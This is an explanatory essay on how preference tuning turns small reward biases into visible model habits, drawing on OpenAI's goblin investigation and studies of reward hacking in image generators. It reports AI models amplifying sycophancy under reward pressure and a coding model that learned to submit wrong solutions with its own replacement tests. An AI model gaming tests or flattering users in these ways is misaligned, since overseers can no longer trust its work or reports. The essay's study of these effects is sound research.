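# Diagnosing what a preference-tuned model learned from its visible failure patterns

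## How preference tuning makes a small bias visible

Preference tuning trains a generative model to produce outputs that people, or a model of people's choices, prefer. Developers apply it to chatbots, coding assistants and image generators, usually once the model can already write or draw reasonably well. It makes the models much more pleasant to use, but it also tends to leave habits that anyone can see without tools, such as oversaturated pictures, a word that recurs in answer after answer, or error handling around code that cannot fail.

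A model's visible habit is evidence about what its training rewarded, because preference tuning makes high-scoring outputs more common. But a habit can enter, grow or change its meaning at any of the several steps between one person's vote and the finished model.

### From a pretrained model to a tuned one

Pretraining adjusts a language model's parameters over a very large corpus until the model gives high probability to each next token (a word or part of a word), given the tokens before it. The model can then continue almost any text in almost any manner, good or bad. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should be aware of the misconception, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers.

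Supervised fine-tuning narrows a model's manner of answering by training it on good answers that people have written to sample prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the recipe that much later work adapts. The team at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs, and the team split each ranking into pairs (nine outputs make 36). Asking for comparisons is practical because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The comparisons are still noisy, since Ouyang's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

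The votes then train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the score. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a fine-tuned language model by replacing its last layer. The link between scores and votes is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two outputs, and their difference is the log-odds of the vote. Equal scores predict an even split, a difference of 0.3 predicts 57 votes to 43, and a difference of 2 predicts 88 to 12. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded votes as probable as possible.

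Only differences enter the formula. Liu and colleagues point out that if the score is a weighted sum of features, the fit amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two outputs' features. A property that both outputs share in every pair cancels, so the votes carry no information about it. Two properties that always occur together get a joint weight, and more votes of the same kind will not separate them.

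In the last step the language model itself changes. It is now the policy, the model whose behaviour the developers are tuning. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (Ouyang and colleagues used one called proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) shifts probability towards answers that score well. A penalty holds the policy near its starting point. The policy maximises

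average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable each output has become. The number β sets the price of drifting. Without that price, as Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) explain in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, a policy can degenerate into gibberish that happens to exploit flaws in the reward.

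This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the ideal tuned policy is

tuned probability of y = starting probability of y × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute this distribution back into the objective: it becomes β log Z minus β times the divergence of the policy from the distribution above. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the match is the best the policy can do.

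Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the solution for the tuned policy to express the reward in terms of that policy. The reward equals β times the log of the tuned probability over the starting probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so DPO can replace the reward scores with the policy's own log-ratios and train directly on the pairs. Training raises the preferred output relative to the rejected one, with larger steps for pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. DPO trains no separate reward model that an investigator could inspect afterwards, but anyone who has both the starting and the tuned model can compute the implicit reward from the ratio of their probabilities.

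The same steps work for outputs other than text. For an image generator, people compare two pictures made from the same prompt, a network learns to score how good a picture is for its prompt, and training shifts the generator towards high scores. DPO skips the scoring network and trains the generator directly on the comparisons. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. Computing the exact probability of a finished picture takes a lot of computation, so tuning methods use the probabilities of the single steps or a bound on the total, but they still push the model towards high-scoring outputs.

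### From a slight lean to a visible habit

Take an invented cooking assistant. Before tuning, 1% of its recipes end with a tip on storing the leftovers. That 1% is the tip's base rate, the frequency of a feature before preference tuning. Suppose that a tip adds δ = 0.3 to the score of any recipe, and that β is 0.1. For two recipes that differ only in the tip, the ideal formula multiplies the odds of the one with the tip by

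exp(δ/β) = exp(3) ≈ 20

If recipes with and without tips otherwise score alike, the same factor of about 20 multiplies the overall odds that a recipe includes tips. Those odds rise from 1:99 to about 20:99, so the share of recipes with tips rises from 1% to about 17%.

A difference of 0.3 means that raters pick the recipe with the tip in 57 comparisons out of 100 when all else is equal, a preference they would hardly notice in themselves. After tuning, though, regular users will start to joke about the tip, because it appears in one recipe out of six instead of one in a hundred.

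The final rate depends on the base rate and on β as much as on the reward. With δ held at 0.3:

| Rate before tuning | β = 0.3 (odds × 2.7) | β = 0.1 (odds × 20) | β = 0.05 (odds × 403) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% | 80% |
| 10% | 23% | 69% | 98% |

The same reward can therefore leave a feature practically invisible or put it in nearly every output, so a habit's frequency alone is a poor measure of how strongly training favoured it. A feature that appears in 17% of outputs may have started at 1% with a real advantage in score, or it may have started at 17% with no advantage.

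Very low values of β occur in practice. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) use β = 0.001 as their example of weak regularisation. At that setting, even δ = 0.01, a lean in the votes far too small to detect by eye, multiplies the odds by about 22,000. They conclude that the loss of variety many people observe after reinforcement learning is the expected result of optimising the objective correctly.

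A small bias can survive among tens of thousands of votes if raters share it, because only the errors that differ from rater to rater average out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through a case in which stress shifts some raters' judgement. If a fifth of the votes come from people whose choices lean 15 percentage points towards one kind of answer, that kind's win rate rises from 50% to 53%. The fitted score difference is then about 0.12, which at β = 0.1 more than triples the odds that the model gives that kind of answer. These numbers are illustrative, and the size of the effect in real training remains unmeasured.

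Work on sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false, gives firmer evidence that the mechanism operates. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then drew several replies from a model that had not been preference-tuned and kept the one with the highest score, which applies pressure from the reward without any training. As the number of draws grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing replies had the higher average score and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This tests the direction of the change, but not the stronger claim that the factor is exactly exp(δ/β).

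### Where the formula stops being exact

The calculation assumes that (1) votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model has fitted them, (2) the feature adds the same δ to every output's score and is independent of everything else that affects the score, (3) training reaches the ideal policy, and (4) there is a single round of training, from a fixed starting model. Real systems violate all four assumptions to some degree.

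The second assumption is the easiest to relax. Shapira and colleagues prove that a behaviour becomes more common under the ideal policy exactly when it correlates positively with exp(r/β) among the starting model's outputs, so the behaviour need not cause the high score. For a feature that is either present or absent, the change also scales with p(1 − p), where p is the base rate, so a feature that the starting model almost never or almost always produces can hardly move unless the reward gap is very large. A win rate can also mislead, because a feature may win most of its comparisons narrowly but lose a few heavily, and end up with the lower average score. Under strong optimisation pressure, a few outputs with extreme scores can determine whether a feature becomes more or less common, whatever the averages are.

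The failure of the third assumption matters more for diagnosis, because it can leave a model with habits that no reward favoured. A run that stops early has typically moved only part of the way, which is harmless. But *ECHO* (2026) describes preference-optimisation runs that collapsed into a few words because the model's internal state shifted in a way common to preferred and rejected outputs. The training loss compares preferred outputs with rejected ones, so it barely penalised a shift that both shared. The paper's experiments cover 17 families of base model. Across runs, models that ranked unseen pairs more accurately tended to get worse ratings from an outside judge (a correlation of −0.78). Someone who saw one of these models repeat a word would be wrong to conclude that raters had liked the word.

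Repeated tuning undoes the fourth. Developers sometimes tune a model, then tune the result again. An appendix to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in the ideal formula, k such rounds with the same reward are equivalent to a single round at β/k. For the storage tip, two rounds at β = 0.1 would give 80%, and three about 99%. In experiments, the equivalence held for the reward model's score but not for true quality, which was higher with repeated rounds than with one round at a low β. Habits can also compound when developers reuse a tuned model's outputs as training data. This happened with the mentions of goblins that OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces to a small unintended reward.

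### Rewards from people and rewards from a program

Votes are no longer the only source of reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides current post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning (which is largely about style), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last of these, a program checks the output, either by comparing the final answer to a maths problem or by running code against a test suite. Models that write code are commonly trained with both kinds of reward, so a habit in their code has at least two possible sources.

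The two rewards affect style differently. Suppose a program gives 1 to code that passes its tests and 0 to code that fails. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of passing code against failing code by about 22,000. Two pieces of code that both pass, one with needless error handling and one without, get the same score, so the factor between them is exp(0) = 1 and their ratio stays the same as in the starting model, as GX-Chen and colleagues also observe. Error handling would then end up about as common as it was among the starting model's passing solutions. If it helps code pass, it was more common among those solutions than among all the starting model's solutions, so training would make it more common overall.

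*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses how a model can settle on one form of correct solution even though the checker scores all correct forms alike. Each update reinforces the forms that appear in the current samples, so a form that becomes rare gets less reinforcement and becomes rarer still. A uniform coding style may therefore have grown from a small initial difference that sampling amplified.

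When a preference reward favours a stylistic feature, Shapira and colleagues attribute the bias to statistical patterns in the raters' choices. When a reward computed by a program favours bad outcomes over good ones, they would call it a specification error, a fault in the checker that someone can in principle find and correct. A diagnosis that confuses the two will lead developers to examine the raters' guidelines when the fault is in the tests, or the reverse.

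### What a diagnosis can be about

Both kinds of reward stand in for something harder to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compression. A score reduces truthfulness, tone, safety and other qualities to one number, which best preserves the traits that are easy to detect. The paper's examples include wordiness, deferential formatting and high-contrast artefacts in images. Such a trait is a proxy feature, a property that went with preferred outputs in training and now earns reward in place of the quality the developers intended. Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting a flaw in the reward while the intended quality stalls or falls. A proxy feature does not always lead to reward hacking. A model that adds more storage tips to its recipes has picked up a harmless mannerism if the tips are useful and the recipes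 stay as good as before.

A blind spot is a defect that the reward does not penalise (its δ in the formula is zero), so training leaves it in place or lets it grow. Some blind spots arise because raters overlook the defect. Others arise because both outputs in every pair have it, in which case it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula and even the most careful rater cannot choose against it. A blind spot grows only when it occurs alongside something the reward favours. For example, if raters prefer answers with storage tips but don't check the temperatures in them, and many tips give a wrong temperature, wrong temperatures will become more common as the tips do. A visible defect can therefore be a by-product of something else that raters liked.

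"The model learned to like storage tips" could mean four different things, and diagnosing each requires different evidence.

The first is a preference in the data. When only one recipe in a pair has a tip, that recipe wins 57% of the time. Anyone with the votes can calculate this rate, but it doesn't explain why those recipes win. They may simply have been more complete.

The next step is to identify the feature that the reward model scores. The voters may have favoured completeness, while the reward model learned to add 0.3 to the score of any recipe whose closing line mentions a refrigerator. To test this, an investigator can add such a line to otherwise unchanged recipes and compare the scores. The result can disagree with the vote count because the reward model generalises from limited examples.

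The tuned policy now has a habit of ending recipes with a tip, which it does in 17% of them. Users see this habit directly, and measuring it requires only outputs from before and after tuning. The collapsed vocabularies show that a habit can exist without a corresponding feature in the reward. A habit can also fail to appear despite a large bonus from the reward model, if the starting model almost never wrote the rewarded text.

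An aim that the policy pursues comes last and is the hardest to establish. The assistant may add the tip because it is trying to help the cook waste less food, or because it has learned to act on beliefs about what a grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. It may also add the tip without any aim, much as a person says "um". All three would produce the same recipes in ordinary use. The recipes would differ when circumstances change, for instance when the cook mentions that twelve guests are about to finish everything, or when the prompt includes a statement that the grader marks down storage tips.

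## Inferring a rewarded feature from a visible habit

A user who meets goblins in one chatbot answer after another will naturally suppose that training rewarded goblins. The step from the habit to the reward depends on four premises:

1. The habit is more frequent than in a fair comparison.
2. Preference tuning caused the increase.
3. The reward favoured outputs with the habit.
4. The feature named in the diagnosis is the one that earned the reward, and not a companion of it.

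Together they support a conclusion about what the reward scored. They leave open why it scored that feature, and whether the tuned model has any aim connected with it. Each premise has rivals that would produce the same complaints from users:

| Premise | Rival explanation | Check that would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent than in a fair comparison | Answers got longer, users changed the subject, or people remember the odd cases | Count the habit per response, on the same prompts, before and after tuning |
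| Preference tuning caused the increase | The cause was new pretraining data, other fine-tuning or a new system prompt | Run saved copies of the model from each stage of training under one system prompt |
| The reward favoured it | Training drifted there without any help from the reward | Score outputs to the same prompt with and without the habit |
| The named feature earned the reward | The reward favours something that usually comes with it | Score counterfactual pairs, which differ in that feature alone |

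Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression only weakly tied to what the passage needs to communicate. A raw count can't identify one, since a lesson on medieval warfare may need the word "siege" in every paragraph. They recommend measuring the share of responses that contain the pattern, then asking annotators in how many of those it was out of place. Investigators should also correct for length, because a longer answer gives any word more chances to appear. They should test a pattern on a different sample from the one in which they found it, because every new release uses some words more often than the last, and anyone who looks for a striking example will find one.

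The cause of a habit is even harder to identify. Developers may change a chatbot's pretrained model, fine-tuning data, reward and system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) all in one release, so comparing releases measures the joint effect of these changes. Developers can run copies of the model from different points in training, but outsiders usually have only the finished product. Wu and colleagues note that user reports cannot isolate the training mechanism inside a service.

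A reward for goblins would make goblins more common, but so would a reward for something that tends to accompany them, such as whimsy, as the result of Shapira and colleagues implies. The difference matters mostly to a developer who wants to remove the habit, because if the reward was for whimsy, a penalty on goblins may just replace them with gnomes.

### How OpenAI found the goblins

OpenAI's account of its goblins, dated 29 April 2026, shows this kind of argument in unusual detail because the company could examine rewards and training data that outsiders never see.

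The investigation began after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked for specific verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody at the company found this especially alarming.

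With GPT-5.4, in March 2026, staff and users noticed a much bigger increase. A second analysis found the words concentrated among people who had selected "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT offered. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

The percentages alone don't show how common the words were. A word that goes from four uses in a million answers to eleven has also risen by 175%. But the increase is well supported, partly because it also appeared outside the company's figures. Arena, a site where visitors compare models' answers to their own prompts, posted a plot of creature words in its traffic across successive GPT models and said the plot confirmed the phenomenon. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post written just before the company gave its explanation, reproduces Arena's statement. Visitors to Arena do not choose a ChatGPT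 personality, so the plot also suggests that the habit was not limited to Nerdy.

OpenAI's staff also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. This is the kind of judgement about context that Wu and colleagues ask for.

### The prompt as a rival to the reward

The two shares for Nerdy give the relative frequency of goblins with and without the personality. Dividing the share of mentions by the share of responses in each group gives

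(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 ÷ 0.342 ≈ 78

Goblin mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as under the other personalities. OpenAI argues that a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly. The argument is limited but sound, since users of the other personalities would also have seen goblins if everyone had started to talk about them.

But the concentration does not show that a reward caused it. The Nerdy system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told the model to undercut pretension through playful language. A model never rewarded for mentioning goblins might still mention them more often under that instruction. People who choose the Nerdy personality may also ask about fantasy games more often.

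System prompts can have effects of this size. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports a small test in which its author asked several models, ten times each, whether goblins are good or bad. GPT-5.5 answered "bad" every time without a system prompt. The same model answered "good" every time with the system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

Counting mentions may also exaggerate the contrast. One user replied to the forum post that GPT-5.5 had brought up goblins after a request for wry humour. The user told the model that the joke was welcome, and goblins and tiny hats then appeared in every other turn. Such a conversation adds many mentions that all stem from the first one, so Wu and colleagues recommend treating the conversation as the unit when estimating uncertainty.

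Changes over time are better evidence against the prompt as the sole explanation. OpenAI's chart shows that from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, mentions of "goblin" rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, or about 40-fold. They rose by 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, and fell under Efficient and Professional. If the wording of the Nerdy prompt stayed the same between the two releases, it cannot by itself explain the rise, and something in the model must have changed. The model might only have become better at following instructions, and so more playful when asked to be, so showing that a reward caused the change requires evidence from the reward itself.

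### What the reward comparison secures

OpenAI used Codex to compare model outputs generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with the creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

Comparing outputs within the same task rules out several rival explanations. Requests about fantasy games cannot explain the difference, because both outputs answer the same request. Engineers' slang, in which a gremlin is an unexplained fault, could explain why the model knows the word, but not why answers that used it received higher rewards.

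Chance is also an unlikely explanation. The company does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with a positive difference in 16. If the reward were unrelated to goblins and each dataset were equally likely to show a positive or negative difference, 16 or more of the 21 would be positive about 1.3% of the time. This evidence would be weaker if the company had audited many reward signals, since at least one of 20 unrelated signals would reach that level nearly a quarter of the time. But the signal that stood out belonged to the personality in which the goblins clustered, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

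So the evidence shows the direction of the reward but not its size. A dataset counts as positive whether the creature words added a hundredth of a point or a whole point, and the remaining quarter of the datasets could contain large differences in the opposite direction. The size matters because the claim is that this reward produced the habit, and a very weak reward might have produced only part of it.

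The ideal formula for a tuned policy gives a rough idea of what would be enough. For a rare word, a 40-fold rise requires the score difference divided by β to equal the natural logarithm of 40, or about 3.7. At β = 0.1 the difference would have to be 0.37, equivalent to winning 59 comparisons out of 100. At β = 0.01 it would be 0.037, or 51 out of 100. Either is possible, and the published account contains neither the score difference nor β. (The calculation also treats the change between two releases as a single round of tuning, which it probably was not.)

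The comparison also does not isolate the word. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the Nerdy reward was meant to favour playfulness. To separate the two, someone would have to replace "goblin" with a plain word, leave the rest of the answer unchanged and score it again. The company's diagnosis, that training gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures, is also broader than the comparison, which covers two words whether or not they occur in a metaphor.

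The longer list of tic words makes a reward for a whole family of creatures more plausible than a reward for "goblin" alone. But the model could have generalised from goblins to raccoons without any reward for raccoons, and the account reports no scores for outputs that mention them. The evidence does not show whether the rewarded feature was the two words, creatures of any kind, or a style of humour in which creatures are common.

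### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

The Nerdy reward applied only under the Nerdy personality's prompt, but a third of all mentions came from responses without that personality. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training in samples with and without the prompt. As mentions increased in samples with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit probably transferred from the samples with the prompt to those without it.

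Transfer would make both rates rise together, but so would some other part of training that made creature words more likely everywhere. To decide between these explanations, the company would have to repeat the training with only the Nerdy reward removed and see whether the increase outside Nerdy disappears, but it reported no such run.

In the training that the company tracked, the rates for Nerdy and everything else rose in the same proportion, so that training cannot have widened the ratio between them. Yet the ratio did widen in ordinary use between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, with a 40-fold rise under Nerdy and a less than fourfold rise under Friendly. These figures need not contradict each other, because training samples differ from users' requests and the two releases may differ by more than one training run. But the account does not reconcile them, so it is unclear how much of the concentration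 came from this reward.

A controlled experiment shows that a habit learned under one personality does not automatically spread to others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on answers that all mention a goblin, using a different system prompt for each model. The model trained with the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt mentioned goblins 61.9 percentage points more often under that prompt than under others. Averaged over three persona prompts, the trained models mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and 0.4% under other prompts.

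The result changed when the team first trained the model on goblins without any system prompt. That stage alone put goblins in 46.4% of answers under the other prompts, and persona training then raised the figure to 68.0%. The same persona training had almost no effect under those prompts in a fresh model, but here the model's default manner already included goblins. Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default persona that influences the model's behaviour under every prompt. Across 120 fine-tuned models and four behaviours, habits tended to spread further when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its default one.

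ChatGPT may well have met this condition, since creature words had already become more common with GPT-5.1. However, the experiment used demonstrations to teach the goblin habit, while the Nerdy reward worked through reinforcement learning. The same paper also tests reinforcement learning, but with a different behaviour. A coding model trained under a programmer's prompt learned to submit wrong solutions along with its own replacement for the tests. It did this in 49.8% of answers under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to exploit the reward. Reinforcement learning can therefore carry a behaviour beyond the prompt under which the model learned it, though a stylistic habit might behave differently.

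OpenAI describes a second route, in which the model's own answers become training data. The reward favours a playful style, and some playful answers contain a goblin, so goblins become more common in the answers the model generates during training. Developers then use some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the model learns to imitate them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin".

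Because of this loop, a later model can learn to mention goblins from examples, without any current reward for doing so. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when the comparison excluded Nerdy. A diagnosis based only on such a model's outputs might attribute the habit to a reward in its own training when that reward had acted on an earlier model, and an inspection of only its own rewards might find nothing wrong.

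OpenAI's repairs were not designed to test what caused the habit. The company retired the Nerdy option in mid-March, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. But Nerdy accounted for two-thirds of all mentions, so removing it would have cut the total by about two-thirds regardless of the cause. For later training, OpenAI both removed the reward signal and filtered out data with creature words. If a later model mentioned goblins less, the drop would not show which of these changes was responsible.

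GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause. Employees testing it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and the company added an instruction to the system prompt. The instruction, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* prints in full, forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request.

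### Objections from outside the company

The account drew much discussion, some of it sceptical. The most useful objection came from a reader in a Hacker News thread, reproduced by the site frontpage, who suspected that the reward for a nerdy manner came from another language model. If so, the explanation leaves open why that model favoured goblins.

The objection does not affect the inference from the habit to the reward, because a developer can locate a faulty reward and switch it off without knowing how the fault arose. The objection does matter for preventing the next case, since the remedy depends on where the preference came from. If human raters enjoyed goblins, the developer should look at the raters and their guidelines. If an LLM judge was instructed to look for nerdy playfulness and counted goblins as a sign of it, the developer should revise the instructions. OpenAI does not say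 which kind of reward it used.

Before the company published its account, the blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a couple of raters were very fond of goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their influence. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes the guess, and a comment under the post, written after the account came out, says Alexander was right. The account supports the part about training rewards but doesn't mention raters' tastes. Another guess, from the Hacker News thread, is that the reward picked up the stereotype that nerds like fantasy. This explains the goblins and trolls better than it explains the pigeons.

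Other critics point to sightings from well before GPT-5.1. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that some users had noticed the creatures for at least a year, which puts the first sightings in spring 2025. OpenAI concedes that the habit may have started earlier, and links to a Reddit thread about the words ChatGPT uses for people.

Early sightings of goblins are compatible with a reward introduced later, because the reward needed some goblins to amplify. Scattered reports also don't include the total number of responses, so they can't show whether goblins were unusually common in 2025 or just memorable. The objection still limits the conclusion, because the account doesn't say when the Nerdy reward was introduced. If early users were right that goblins were unusually common, and the reward came later, then something else had already begun to raise the frequency, and the Nerdy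 reward would have amplified the habit rather than started it.

A few readers suspected a deliberate joke or a publicity stunt. The figures cannot rule this out, because they come from the company under suspicion. Arena's plot independently supports the rise in creature words, but nobody outside the company has been able to repeat the comparison of rewards. On the other hand, the company's account is not especially flattering, since it describes measuring the habit in November, not thinking much of it, and starting to train another model before finding the cause.

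### When no habit is visible

The four premises support inferring a reward from an observed habit, but they don't support inferring that training rewarded no proxy feature because the model has no visible habit. People often assume this converse without stating it. It would require a different assumption, that every rewarded feature becomes common and conspicuous enough for someone to see.

The goblins are a counterexample. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of attempts to elicit them from successive GPT models. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times it was asked for a creature beginning with G. When asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins once in ten attempts, and the three later models never did. The paper presents this as evidence against an effect of preference tuning, on the reasonable-sounding ground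 that such an effect should show up there.

Ten one-word answers can fail to show the goblin habit even if the model has it. The habit consisted largely of goblins in metaphors, and a one-word answer has no room for a metaphor. Ten attempts will also usually miss a word that appears in one answer out of a hundred. A habit confined to the Nerdy personality would have been absent from 97.5% of ChatGPT's responses, however strongly the reward favoured it. A system prompt, such as the Codex instruction, can also keep a word out of the answers without changing the trained model.

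Some rewarded features leave nothing to count, such as those the starting model almost never produced. A reward can also make something rarer, such as disagreement with the user, and readers seldom notice what an answer leaves out. Another commenter in the frontpage copy of the Hacker News thread worried that, while goblins stand out, less obvious biases may be present in every conversation.

Bogdanovici argues in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that goblins were comic and easy to search for, but that training for a personality could equally have spread a sentence rhythm, a preferred way of building an argument or a lower tolerance for negativity. A search for creature words would have missed all of these. Bogdanovici offers them as possibilities and does not measure them.

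## Rewarded tastes and unpunished defects in images

Only OpenAI could examine the reward behind its goblins. Work on image generators is more open because several of the reward models developers use are public, so researchers can train copies of one generator on different rewards and compare the pictures.

Comparing models tuned with different rewards helps to distinguish two kinds of image artifacts, the flaws that come from how a model makes pictures. Some are tastes that the reward favours, such as unnaturally coloured sunsets. Others are defects that the reward does not penalise, such as a hand with seven fingers. If an artifact appears under one reward but not another, the first reward probably favours it. If it appears under all of them, probably none of them penalises it. A developer has to weaken the reward for a taste but add a penalty for a defect.

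### One generator under several rewards

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with Janus-Pro, an open model that generates images from text prompts. They trained copies of it on the same prompts for about 3,000 steps and changed only the reward.

| Reward | What raises the score | Look of the pictures after training |
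|---|---|---|
| Human Preference Score (HPS), a network trained on people's choices between pictures | Resemblance to pictures that people chose | Vivid backgrounds, striking and often oversaturated colours |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | Objects from the prompt that the detector can find | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| ORM, a fine-tuned language model that reads images | A match between picture and prompt | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
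| HPS and Grounding DINO together | Both | Still saturated and unrealistic |

The team tracked eight automatic scores during training. Most moved in line with these looks, though three showed no consistent rise under any reward. Under HPS, the scores for human preference and aesthetics rose, while those for composition and fit to the prompt fell. Under the detector or ORM, the pattern reversed. The HPS run's scores also began to collapse early, soon after step 1,200.

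The colours are good evidence that HPS favours vivid images, since they became vivid only where HPS was part of the reward. The simple scenes are harder to interpret, because an object detector gives no points for an empty background but finds one large object in the middle more easily than a small one behind a fence. Simplicity then accompanies the rewarded feature without being rewarded itself, as goblins may have accompanied whimsy.

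Other flaws appeared under every reward. Tennis rackets had impossible shapes, people had duplicate limbs, and in one picture a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues call this a systematic blind spot and say the model exploits it. Their measurements support a weaker claim, that training failed to remove the artifacts. A model that made these errors before training could keep making them without exploiting anything. The measurements also don't show that artifacts generally became more common. When GPT-4o graded realism on the WISE benchmark, the smaller Janus-Pro model's score rose from 0.36 before training to between 0.41 and 0.48 after it, depending on the reward. The larger model's score fell from 0.55 to 0.47 under HPS but rose to 0.58 under ORM.

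A flaw that all the runs share could also have a cause outside the rewards. For example, Janus-Pro may be unable to draw a proper racket, whatever the incentive. But all the rewards might instead favour the flaw, which would make it a rewarded taste. Telling these explanations apart requires scoring flawed and clean pictures directly with the rewards.

### Why 0.5 means blindness

Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images with the help of human judges. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but only one contained visible artifacts. A reward model received 1 point for scoring the clean image higher, half a point for a tie and 0 for scoring the flawed image higher. Its accuracy was the average of these points over all pairs.

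| Reward model | Accuracy | Clean image higher | Flawed image higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 0.42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |
| HPS | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 | 86 | 24 | 92 |
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| ArtifactReward | 0.80 | 161 | 39 | 2 |

A coin toss would average 0.5 accuracy, and so would a reward model that gave both images in every pair the same score. In either case, the scores don't indicate which image has the extra limb. An accuracy near 0 would mean that the model consistently scores the flawed image higher.

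HPS's results on the 202 pairs can't be distinguished from chance, since a fair coin would land at least this far from an even split more than a third of the time. The Aesthetic Score, a network that predicts how people will rate a picture's beauty, scored the flawed image higher in 118 pairs and the other image higher in 84. A coin would produce a split this uneven only about 2% of the time. The artifacts themselves probably don't raise the score, but the flawed images may have had more of something else that does.

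ImageReward, another model trained on human comparisons, is an exception to this blind spot, as it preferred the clean image about twice as often as the flawed one. Hong and colleagues did not train Janus-Pro on ImageReward, but if their explanation is right, doing so should reduce the artifacts somewhat.

In the middle of the table, Grounding DINO and HPS have similar accuracies, 0.58 and 0.53, but they would affect training differently. Grounding DINO tied on 143 pairs and preferred the clean image in 46 of the 59 it separated (78%), so it would usually favor neither image. HPS never tied, and its choices had almost nothing to do with the artifacts, so it would favor one image in every pair, mostly for other reasons.

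The two images in each pair can differ in colour, pose and composition as well as in the flaw, so these are not counterfactual pairs. For the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors", HPS gave the clean image 0.280 and the flawed one 0.299. It may have deducted a little for the flaw and added more for the colours. Pairs that differ only in the flaw would show whether it did. But ordinary pairs better predict what training will do, because Shapira and colleagues' result depends on how a feature correlates with reward among the model's actual outputs. Training will not make extra limbs rarer if stronger preferences outweigh a small penalty for them.

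### Adding the missing penalty

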